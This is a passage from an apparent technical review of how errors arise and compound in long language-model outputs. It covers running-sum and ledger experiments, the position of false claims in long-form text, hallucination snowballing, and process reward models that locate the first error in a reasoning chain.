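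With a clean history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but larger ones lost less accuracy, and three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. With wrong replies in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as the share of wrong replies rose. Scale did not prevent this decline, which also occurred in the three largest models. The paper shows the size of the decline only as curves.

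Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of a useful ability: a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt by picking up the pattern and continuing it. A history full of wrong totals is also a pattern, and larger models are generally better at continuing patterns.

They also examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). Nobody manipulated the history in these runs, so the objection to the failed-edit figures applies here too.

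### Risk that rises before any error

Self-conditioning can only affect errors after the first one, because until then the context contains no errors. It therefore cannot explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns without a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. Its tasks repeat one operation N times: shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, or multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are matrices from quantum mechanics. The five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, could not use tools. An output counted as correct only if every position was right. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed more sharply than a constant error rate would produce. The length at which half the outputs were correct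 ranged from 7 to 344.

The study fits this cliff with the formula

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how fast the effective rate grows with N. When α = 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α lay between 1.003 and 1.10, which looks harmless, but the exponent makes small differences count. With β₀ = 0.001:

| Length N | Accuracy if α = 1 | Accuracy if α = 1.02 |
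|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 150 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Three other formulas with a sharp fall fit about as well, so the data establish the fall but not its exact shape. The study concludes that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. If so, earlier errors can't be the cause, because a fully correct output contains none. There are two possible exceptions. Some of the models reason before answering, and that reasoning may contain mistakes. Each prompt also held ten problems, so an error in one could have affected the next. The simplest reading is that longer problems carry a higher risk of error at each position even while everything is still correct, though the study leaves the mechanism open.

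Models may make errors because they lose their place. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested frontier models on copying strings made up of two different symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer. Accuracy also fell when strings of the same length contained more near-identical repeats, which make positions harder to tell apart.

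*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tracked several kinds of error separately within the same runs. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record had a four-character code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had seen so far, the code in capitals and the sum of the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in its context.

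Over 20 runs, the model never miscounted the records. Errors in codes and sums stayed at around 4 per 1,000 steps, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. But the hazard of a first duplicate error rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second.

The duplicates had become harder to detect. When the earlier copy was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second, so its miss rate did not rise. But copies from 150 or 300 steps back could only occur later in the run, and the model missed 28 of 160 of these in the second half. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

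Serval then counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history. The duplicate error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Eight errors are too few to measure the rise precisely, but they suggest it doesn't depend on self-conditioning.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

A model can also carry a wrong value forward without making any new mistakes, as in the invoice example. Serval tested this on the counter. Around step 100, he changed the count in the model's latest reply so that it was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and did not correct it.

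In a second set of runs, a reminder of the last valid count came before each new record. All 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model could use the right number when given one, but did not work it out from the number of records in its context.

Added text could also make the counter wrong. The model miscounted in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded every record, and in none without the block. A list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors to about a quarter of their usual rate but also led to miscounting in all 20 runs.

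Repeating the exact count before every record prevented this damage. In runs of 200 steps with the irrelevant block, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length did not help. In another 15 runs, the model got a single reminder just after its first miscount. Five of these runs never returned to the correct count, and only four returned to it and stayed correct to the end. The reminders were always right because the experimenter's software counted the messages. An agent in use would need a similarly reliable source for the count.

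A counter that rises by 1 is about the easiest thing for a model to track. Sinha and colleagues' running sum requires a lookup and an addition at every turn, which probably explains why it failed within a few turns while the undisturbed counter lasted 400.

### Thinking before answering

In the results so far, the models had to answer immediately. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think first, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of wrong replies in the history, even when every earlier reply was wrong.

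They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern. Or the models may approach every turn afresh because the software deletes each turn's reasoning before the next one. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. The models didn't need those answers because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the context, so they could add up the whole list again.

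Ordinary Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse as the share of errors in the context rose. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the context, because otherwise they stopped reasoning after a few turns. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of deleting old reasoning.

Thinking also greatly increases how much a model can do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and found the largest number each could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all four.

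Thinking does not protect models from every kind of error in the context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before writing their own solution. The attempts came from other strong models or the model itself, and the problems were ones that those models sometimes solved and sometimes did not. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the percentages of correct answers were:

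| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The problems are the same in every column, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. The extra text alone cannot explain it either, because adding correct attempts generally raised accuracy. The strongest models lost only a few points, and on other competitions they sometimes lost none.

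Accuracy still fell on most tests when the models were told in the prompt that the attempt was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had itself judged the attempt wrong, whereas the Nemotron models largely recovered in such runs. On a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24, solutions written with the wrong attempt in the prompt were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it.

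Qwen3 models showed opposite results in the two studies. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of errors. A thinking model can easily recompute a wrong total in the running sum. It is harder to catch the error in a wrong attempt at a competition problem, because the reasoning is plausible, the problem is hard for the model, and the prompt includes an instruction to read the attempt closely.

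Bare wrong answers can also have a strong effect if they concern the question being asked. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy fell by 10 to 42 percent after one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62 percent after five. On multiple-choice science questions, models often repeated the wrong option from the context. The options were planted at random, so the models would not have made all of these mistakes without them.

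### Removing mistakes from the context

Sinha and colleagues tried to remedy earlier mistakes by telling models to verify the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the beginning. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context windows, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

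Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns worked better, and the shorter this window, the longer the model kept going. But this remedy suits the running sum unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the new word to work out the next total. In the ledger task, a short window would prevent the model from recognising a code from 300 steps earlier. A short window also doesn't correct a total that is already wrong, as the planted error in the ledger's counter showed.

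Some tasks can instead be split into separate prompts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tried this on the Pauli strings. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. If the error rate were constant, splitting would have made no difference, because the chances of getting each part right would multiply to the same overall chance. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less on the full task, because it often made mistakes when putting the parts together.

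*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared showing small coding models their own failed attempts with having them start again. Seeing a failed attempt lowered scores by 6.1 percentage points. Adding a similar amount of code from solved, unrelated tasks did not lower them, so the longer prompt was not the cause. The drop appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not in those with 7 billion, which did slightly better when they reflected on their failures.

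If a model always picks its most probable next token, deleting a failed action and starting again means the model will repeat that action, because the same context produces the same output. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found this in agents built on small models. Even with the failures left in the context, 31 percent of failed actions were exact copies of one that had already failed in the same run. In a test on 24 tasks, an instruction not to repeat failed actions had no clear effect. Random sampling would make the output vary.

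A more selective method keeps what is useful in an earlier attempt and removes the rest. Cheng and colleagues had models outline their own strategy and then use it to filter the wrong attempt. On difficult science questions, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 34.2 to 58.4 percent, about the same as with no attempt in the context. On a mathematics tournament, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 20.5 to 45.8 percent, still well below the 58.6 percent it reached without the attempt. The filtering relies on the model to identify which steps are sound, and the extra calls at least double the computation.

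## Where do false statements appear in long factual text, and do they spread?

Errors may spread less in factual writing than in calculation. Every total in a running sum depends on the one before it, but a wrong birth date in a biography has little bearing on where the person went to school. Researchers need to score the parts of a text separately to test whether errors spread less.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

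The usual measure is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are true. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a checker looks up each one. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three atomic facts. If the year were wrong, precision would be two thirds. The measure ignores omissions, so a short and cautious text can score 100 percent.

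Checkers differ mainly in the evidence they use. FActScore compares each claim with one Wikipedia page, and SAFE runs several Google searches per claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources in a checker called BAFE. If the Wikipedia page does not support a claim, BAFE runs one Google search and counts the claim as false only if the search results don't support it either. On 786 claims from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for SAFE and 70 percent for FActScore. A checker that errs on one claim in ten cannot measure the exact error rate of a mostly accurate text, but it can still compare texts if its mistakes don't depend on length or position.

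A model that judges a whole text at once doesn't detect errors equally well throughout it. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o generally detected errors less reliably as responses got longer, and less reliably in the middle of a response than at either end. Such a judge could make errors seem concentrated at the beginning and end of a text even if they were spread evenly.

### Longer answers are less accurate

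Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision was 94.5 percent at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at about 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent over the same range.

These averages understate how much worse the added text is. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and claims are evenly spread, the other 400 words would have to be 89.5 percent correct to give the overall 90.5 percent. Their error rate would be 10.5 percent, almost double the 5.5 percent in the first 100 words.

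Much of the drop occurs by the second sentence. In a related test, the first sentence of a biography was 97.1 percent correct, the second 92.0 percent, and all sentences after the first 90.8 percent. Those later sentences averaged about 60 claims per biography. If each claim carried the same risk of being false, the median first false claim after the opening sentence would be the eighth, and only 0.3 percent of biographies would have no false claims after that sentence. The real share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in biographies of obscure people.

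### Testing three explanations

Longer texts might be less accurate because early errors cause later ones, because a long context makes accurate writing harder, or because the model runs out of facts it has learned reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested each explanation on the biographies.

To test whether errors spread, they marked each claim 1 if false and 0 if true, and calculated how strongly each mark correlated with later ones. The autocorrelation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. They describe the effect as weak, but if 10 percent of all claims are false, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about twice as often after a false claim (19 percent) as after a true one (9 percent). If each claim depends only on the one before it, a false claim leads to about 0.1 additional false claims in total. Neighbouring claims also tend to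 share a sentence and a subject, which could make them correlate even if errors didn't spread.

Correlation cannot settle the matter, so Zhao and colleagues also planted errors. GPT-4o continued each biography once from its own first sentence and once from a version with altered facts. For Harrison Ford, for example, the birth date changed from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The percentages of correct claims were:

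| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08 | 92.01 | 90.79 |
| Altered | 82.95 | 91.50 | 91.17 |

The text after a false opening was no less accurate overall. But the planted error was mild, since 83 percent of the claims in the altered sentences were still correct. The alteration made another 14 percent of the opening claims false. If each false claim makes the next one 10 percentage points more likely to be false, as the autocorrelation would imply, accuracy should fall by at most 1.4 points on average for the next claim and by less over a whole sentence. The 0.5-point drop in the second sentence is consistent with that. The experiment is good evidence against a wrong detail causing a large cascade of errors, but it could easily miss a small, short-lived effect.

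The test of the long-context explanation had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section fell only slightly, from 92.50 to 92.26 percent. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision in the career section rose slightly. A longer first section presumably contains more false claims, so this result is also evidence against errors spreading from one topic to another.

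To test whether the model runs out of facts, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two. They combined outputs so that each topic contributed the same number of words in both conditions. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0 to 88.3 percent. If the first 200 words on a topic are 88.3 percent correct in both conditions, the next 200 must be about 84 percent correct.

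They conclude that fact exhaustion is the main cause. It is the best supported of the three proposed causes, but changing the topic also takes the model away from its earlier mistakes, so the comparison alone cannot distinguish a shortage of facts from errors that spread within a topic. All these experiments used GPT-4o, and none directly measured which facts the model had learned.

### Running out of things to describe

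Image descriptions allow a more direct test, because experimenters can control how much there is to describe. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied three models that take both images and text as input (LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4) on 500 photographs. Hallucinations, here meaning objects that a description mentions but the picture does not contain, were more common late in a response.

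Cropping the photograph to its central third made hallucinations appear earlier. Putting two true sentences about the image in the prompt and asking for other details had the same effect, and adding more such sentences made hallucinations appear earlier still. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to both changes leaving less to describe, so the model turns sooner to objects it has not clearly recognised. The added sentences also lengthen the context, which could itself cause errors, but this can't explain the effect of cropping, which adds no text.

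The models also often invented the same objects for an image when the prompt changed. Across responses to five different prompts about the same image, objects that appeared in only one response made up about 30 percent of the hallucinations. If chance slips early in a response were the main cause, the invented objects should have varied more from prompt to prompt.

### The ends of long summaries

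A model that summarises a document has the facts in its context, so it relies much less on facts learned in training. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, still found that the source supported later claims in a summary less well than earlier ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into claims, used another model to score how well the source supported each one, and averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary.

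Llama's long summaries scored 0.73 to 0.77 in the first fifth and 0.58 to 0.69 in the last, which was 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four fifths. Its summaries of scientific papers and government reports also tended to score lower in the last fifth. Mistral was the exception, with a last fifth that sometimes scored higher than the rest and never more than 5.5 points lower.

When people summarized news articles, their summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, while the scores of Llama's summaries of the same articles did not recover. This makes it less likely that the decline occurs just because summaries naturally put the main points first and less certain material last. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect the attention mechanism. In Llama, the last sentence of a summary attracted nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one,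 whereas Mistral spread its attention about evenly. They take this as a sign that Llama relies increasingly on its own text instead of the source. This is weak evidence for a cause, since the two models differ in many other ways. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. It matches each claim with the single best-supporting part of the source, so a closing sentence that combines several parts can score badly without being wrong.

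Summarising a document in chunks and then merging the results nearly removed the decline, reducing the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 to 2.0 points. The attention account could explain this, but so could simpler ones, because each partial summary is short and draws on new material.

Errors don't always become more common towards the end of a text. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase at later claim positions in one collection of model outputs. Its plotted results cover outputs of at most 12 claims, which may be too short for a model to run out of material.

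### Do false claims come in runs?

Two newer studies argue that errors in factual text make later errors more likely. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for five facts about a topic in a single query. Accuracy fell from 51.3 percent on the first fact to 30.1 percent on the fifth. It also fell from 45 to 24 percent after three wrong answers in a row. Almost all the models did better when they answered the same questions one at a time, so missing knowledge doesn't explain every error. But half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so the difficulty of some topics could alone produce runs of wrong answers, just as difficulty could explain the coding agent's failed edits.

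In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families with thinking turned off, and had Claude check their claims by web search. He estimated the rate of false claims at the start and end of a response and found that the relative increase tended to be larger in bigger models. The table gives his estimates for Qwen3 on a set of open-domain questions. The end rate and the rise in percentage points were calculated from those estimates.

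| Parameters | False at start (%) | False at end (%) | Rise (points) | Relative rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0 | 71.8 | 8.8 | 14 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3 | 56.9 | 18.6 | 49 |
| 4 billion | 26.5 | 49.4 | 22.9 | 87 |
| 8 billion | 21.2 | 41.7 | 20.5 | 97 |
| 14 billion | 18.7 | 34.1 | 15.4 | 82 |
| 32 billion | 11.1 | 28.1 | 17.0 | 153 |

The table doesn't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, at least in the ordinary sense of "reliable", because the largest model makes the fewest false claims at both the start and the end. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the rise in percentage points shows no clear trend. The relative rise grows mainly because larger models start with a lower rate of false claims.

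The same applies to his measure of snowballing, which divides the chance of a false claim after a false one by the chance after a true one. He counted only responses with both true and false claims, to reduce the influence of topic difficulty. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion parameters, but the difference between the two chances was 20 or 21 percentage points in all three models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

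Even these mixed responses vary in difficulty. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was false 50 percent of the time after a false one and 29 percent after a true one. If half of the responses had an error rate of 15 percent and the other half 60 percent, the figures would be 51 and 29 percent even if no claim influenced another. Fact exhaustion would widen the gap, because neighbouring claims late in a response are both more likely to be false.

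Chakrabarti's experiment is stronger evidence. He ran a larger model from the same family alongside the one being tested. Where their predictions diverged sharply, he lowered the probability of words on which the models disagreed by an unusual amount, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This cut false claims in the rest of the response by 35 to 74 percent. When he applied it only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21 to 60 percent of the false claims that would have followed. What a model writes just after an error evidently affects its later claims. But the adjustment uses the larger model's probabilities, so it may steer the text towards safer claims whether or not the earlier error had raised the risk of another.

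### Defending a wrong verdict

The clearest cases of one false statement leading to another come from yes-or-no questions. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, the model correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) named this pattern hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 500 questions of each of three types: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered 60, 83 and 67 percent of them incorrectly. The researchers then extracted the false claim from the model's explanation of each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. The three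 models rejected 67, 87 and 94 percent of their own false claims.

Snowballing happens only when a model starts with its answer to a question that it cannot answer in a single calculation. The GPT models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. The explanation that follows has to fit an answer that the model gave before working through the question.

A model that simply favoured "No" would seem to snowball on every prime-number question, because all the numbers were prime, which made "No" the wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the later question about the factor. The flight and senator questions avoid this problem, because the wrong answer to the first question was "Yes" and the right answer to the check was "No". GPT-4 still rejected 94 percent of its false claims about flights and 74 percent of its false claims about senators.

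Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to 9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 4 percent for GPT-4, but results for Llama 2 were mixed. When a question combined three problems of the same type, both GPT models again got more than half of the questions wrong, and over 65 percent of those errors snowballed. On these questions, the models often went back to answering before working through the problem. The next section covers mistakes that can occur within the reasoning itself.

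### Does dependence explain the difference?

Zhao and colleagues' results and the snowballing experiments are compatible if an error spreads more when later text depends more on it. A biography can give a false birth date and still be accurate about almost everything else. But if a model wrongly says that a prime number is not prime, it cannot truthfully justify that answer, because a prime has no factors to cite. It can then avoid further falsehoods only by retracting the answer or leaving it unexplained. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 retract a wrong answer in a few cases.

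*The Hallucination Snowball* gives an example, with newer models, of later text that depends heavily on an error. Researchers planted 346 false figures at the first stage of a pipeline in which four agents worked in turn to produce a financial analysis. Later agents used the figures in calculations, then turned the results into prose and conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72 percent of the errors at the first stage but only 51 percent at the last, and 24 percent went completely undetected in the final output.

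Logical dependence can't be the whole explanation, however. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Each correct output letter depends only on the matching input letter, so a mistake doesn't change the right answer for the next letter. The researchers edited the letters a model had already written and had it write the next one again. Making correct letters wrong reduced accuracy, and correcting wrong letters raised it by less. The share of errors in the whole output so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Longer output also reduced accuracy, but 95 percent of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

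This looks like the self-conditioning found in running sums. The model may also use its earlier output to keep its place in the input, in which case wrong letters would make it lose its place. In either case, many errors in the context can harm later answers even when those answers don't logically depend on them. Zhao and colleagues altered only a few claims in one sentence, so their biographies contained too few planted errors to test this.

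Errors need not accelerate even when later text has to agree with earlier text, as it does in fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, found that the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to a story's length. The number should grow faster than that if each contradiction made others much more likely. It should also grow faster if every pair of statements had the same small chance of conflicting, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

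None of these studies tested the dependence explanation directly by planting two kinds of error in the same biographies and having the same model continue each version. For example, one version could give a wrong birthday and another a wrong profession, which would affect almost every later sentence about the person's career.

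## Where does a chain of reasoning go wrong, and which position does most harm?

In a mathematical derivation, most steps use the results of earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can damage more of the solution than one near the end. But the model also has more time to correct an early mistake. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger. One group concludes that errors in the first step do the most harm, while another concludes that errors in the last step do.

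### Where first errors fall

To find first errors, people have to read solutions step by step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark each line of a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative line. The average solution has almost 11 labels and about 86 percent of solutions are wrong, so the first error must fall around line 10 on average.

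Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong solutions that their automatic checker had rated highly, so obvious mistakes are underrepresented and this figure is not typical of the model's mistakes. The lines are also short, often a single equation.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used larger steps, each a paragraph with one complete piece of reasoning. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step, and a solution stayed in the dataset only if three of at most five experts agreed. About 30 percent of solutions were dropped for lack of agreement, presumably including many whose first error is hard to locate.

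| Problem set | Average steps in solutions with an error | Steps where many first errors fall | Share of right answers reached despite an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 5.3 | 1 to 4 | 3.5 |
| MATH (competition) | 6.8 | 1 to 4 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 2 to 6 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 8.6 | 2 to 6 | 51.8 |

Because the solutions are short, a large share of first errors would fall in these early-looking steps even if every step were equally risky. If each step had a 10 percent risk of error, 66 percent of first errors in seven-step solutions would fall in steps 1 to 4, and 60 percent of those in nine-step solutions would fall in steps 2 to 6.

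The last column shows that many errors do not make the final answer wrong. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with a correct final answer contain an error. The experts also counted missing justifications as errors, and a solution that lacks one can still reach the correct answer.

Other datasets show different patterns. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, solutions average six steps. First errors cluster at steps 2 and 3 and become much rarer after step 4. Early errors are mostly about which sounds are present and what they are like, while reasoning errors are more common later.

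*VisualPRM* (2025) reports that, on problems with images, the share of wrong steps is lower in the first three steps and then rises. It attributes the rise to harder problems, which need more steps and so make up a larger share of the solutions that reach step 10.

Stronger models also tend to start well. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models usually began correctly and went wrong after a few steps. But the graders also marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so the number of wrong steps would rise after the opening even if the models made no further mistakes.

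Difficulty and position are easier to separate in artificial problems. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) gave models plain written descriptions of mazes with locked doors and keys, and asked for the route. As the required route got longer, first errors moved towards the start. For example, an error at step 5 was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. A fixed risk per step cannot explain this, because it would make an error at step 5 equally likely in both.

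Yet the success rate fell with route length L roughly as exp(−L/L₀), as it would if every step carried the same risk. L₀ ranged from 1.6 steps for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If this fit is accurate, the average risk per step does not depend on route length, so a lower risk later in long routes must offset the higher risk at their start.

Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that models struggle to plan the whole route when a problem is complex. Their examples support this, since models often left out a necessary detour, such as fetching a key. An early first error may therefore mean that the problem is hard rather than that the opening step is dangerous.

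### Process reward models

Labelling by hand is slow. The 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each. Researchers therefore train process reward models (PRMs), which take a problem and a partial solution and score the latest step. In Lightman and colleagues' version, a step's score is the probability that it is correct, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores. Steps with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 give a solution score of 0.17. The team solved 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems by choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions to each.

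A PRM can also locate the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error.

The meaning of a score depends on the labels used in training. Human labels record whether a step is correct. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method called Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution many times from the same step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If a step contains a wrong sum, but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in eight of ten continuations, a human would mark the step wrong, while its Monte Carlo label would be 0.8. A correct step that leads to a dead end could have a Monte Carlo label near zero.

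Pandit and colleagues see a weakness in process reward models (PRMs) because the score does not establish whether a step is correct. But a drop in the Monte Carlo label from one step to the next directly measures harm, which human labels do not.

Automatic checkers also misjudge where the first error is. They are usually graded by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of how often they pick the exact first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often they pass a correct one. A checker that passes everything scores zero. One leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker checkers marked nearly every step in *Hard2Verify* as correct.

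When models guess wrongly where the first error in a solution is, many of their guesses are close. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that on PRM800K solutions, which had a median of 12 steps, about a quarter of wrong guesses were within one step of the first error and nearly half were within two.

Long reasoning is harder to check. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a slightly different task, finding the wrong sections in reasoning that averaged over 4,000 tokens. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 score of 40.8 percent.

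### Evidence that the first step matters most

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied models that write long reasoning before they answer. They treated the word "Alternatively" as the boundary between steps, so the first step is a model's whole first approach to the problem.

One study had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B each solve 60 AIME problems 64 times. To judge the first step of each solution, it kept only that step, made the model answer immediately, and counted the step as correct if the answer was right. In the DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40 percent lower on average when the first step was incorrect, and the correlation between first-step and final correctness was 0.60. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

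Hard problems could cause both wrong first steps and wrong final answers. Liao and colleagues excluded problems that the model always or never solved and sorted the rest into three groups by success rate. In the hardest group, where success rates were at most 33 percent, accuracy was 43 percent lower after an incorrect first step. If this means percentage points, differences between problems cannot explain the whole drop, because success rates within the group differ by less than 33 points.

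The definition of a correct first step is a bigger problem. A first step with no mistakes can count as incorrect if it has not yet reached the answer. A first step that counts as correct has often nearly solved the problem, so the model only needs to keep the answer it has. The correlation could therefore arise even if no first step contained a mistake.

To test cause and effect, the researchers placed a text of their own at the start of the model's reasoning. They took the closing summary from a run that had reached the right answer and removed the sentences that stated the answer outright. They left the rest intact in one version. In another, they changed the answer wherever it still appeared, by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively". The percentages of correct final answers were:

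| Model | Intact text | Altered text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |

Although the altered text comes first, it contains a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, which makes it more like an error in the last step. The comparison also overstates the harm, because the intact text gives the model almost the whole solution, and part of the difference is the benefit of that help. Measuring the harm alone would have required a third condition with no inserted text.

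Their benchmark LaBoR, short for Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning, includes this condition and uses first steps that a model actually wrote. They built it as follows:

1. They collected about 100 competition problems and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write up to eight first steps for each, which gave 667 usable steps.
2. They removed the steps after which the model could immediately give the right answer, leaving 495.
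3. They had this model and a 14-billion-parameter relative continue from each remaining step, and removed it if either reached the right answer. This left 301.
4. They kept one step per problem, for a total of 53.

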